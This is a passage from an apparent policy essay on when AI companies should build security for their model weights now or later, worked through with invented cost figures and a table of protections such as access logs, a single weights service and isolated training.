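Many protections can also be split into a part built now and a part added later. In the first row of the table, securing now costs $44 million and waiting costs $68 million. Suppose the company can route all access to its weights through one service for $3 million, with no drag, and that this lowers the later cost of full protection from three times the original price to the original price. Waiting then costs $3 million for the preparation, $16 million for the expected retrofit and $20 million for the expected theft, or $39 million in all, which is less than either original choice. The SL5 Task Force's plan to build the slow parts first and impose the inconvenient rules later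 follows the same reasoning, although its slow parts cost far more than $3 million.

Applied to an AI company, the rule gives roughly these answers:

| Protection | Cost of adding it later | Drag before it is needed | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service through which all programs reach the weights | High, since engineers must find and rewrite every program | Low | From the start |
| Logs of who opened which files | Low for future logs, but nobody can recreate the missing ones | Very low | From the start |
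| New projects closed to other teams by default | Rises as staff and projects multiply | Low in a company with many teams, annoying in a tiny one | Before rapid growth |
| Shielded rooms and special power supplies | High, with years of lead time | Low until staff have to work there | When planning the next building |
| Training with no outside connections | Moderate if jobs already use few connections | High | Try it on a few jobs now, extend it when a model warrants it |
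| Encrypted training | Depends on the chips | Very high on older chips | Ask for the feature when ordering chips, switch it on when it is fast enough |

These are judgements, and a company with different systems might reach different ones. The entry for logs is probably the least controversial. The State Department discovered the 2023 theft of its email through detailed logs, which it could not have obtained afterward.

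### Companies that cannot foresee their threats

This analysis is of limited use to a growing company, which cannot estimate the chance of a threat that nobody has thought of. A young company may also fail or change its product long before it needs strong protection. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of ever needing the $20 million system, a retrofit would cost three times as much, and a theft in the meantime has an expected cost of only $1 million. Waiting then has an expected cost of $13 million, compared with $20 million for building the system now. The company may also find it much easier to raise $60 million after it succeeds than $20 million before. Rules written for one particular threat are especially likely to be wasted.

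But *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations* criticises the older wait-and-see models for assuming that a company can reduce its uncertainty only by waiting, when it can also do so by acting. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) likewise treats secure engineering before release as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty about flaws, and to make attacks more expensive.

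The invented figures can show what such knowledge is worth. The company thinks its chance of needing the protection is either 20 or 80 percent, with both equally likely. A retrofit costs three times the original price, and the expected theft loss is $20 million. Waiting costs $50 million on average, so the company would secure now for $44 million. If a $1 million security review can determine which chance is correct, the company secures now for $44 million if it is 80 percent and waits, at an expected cost of $32 million, if it is 20 percent. The average cost is $38 million, or $39 million including the review, which is $5 million less than securing now without a review. A real review would be less conclusive and therefore worth less.

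Several of the early purchases in the table, including the single route to the weights, also help against threats that nobody has identified. Logs, for instance, can reveal an attack that no one predicted. A small company's money is better spent on these purchases than on an expensive defence against one imagined attacker.

The objection is weakest for the leading AI developers. They know what they have to protect and have known for years that governments may try to steal it. Some publish estimates of when their models will become dangerous enough to need stronger security. They are unsure about the date and about the attackers' best methods, but both uncertainties are reasons to prepare protections that take a long time to build.

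Postponing a protection also works only if someone revisits the decision, and Microsoft did not do so in time with its old consumer keys. A company could give each postponement a named owner and an expiry date, as Google did with exceptions to its new network.
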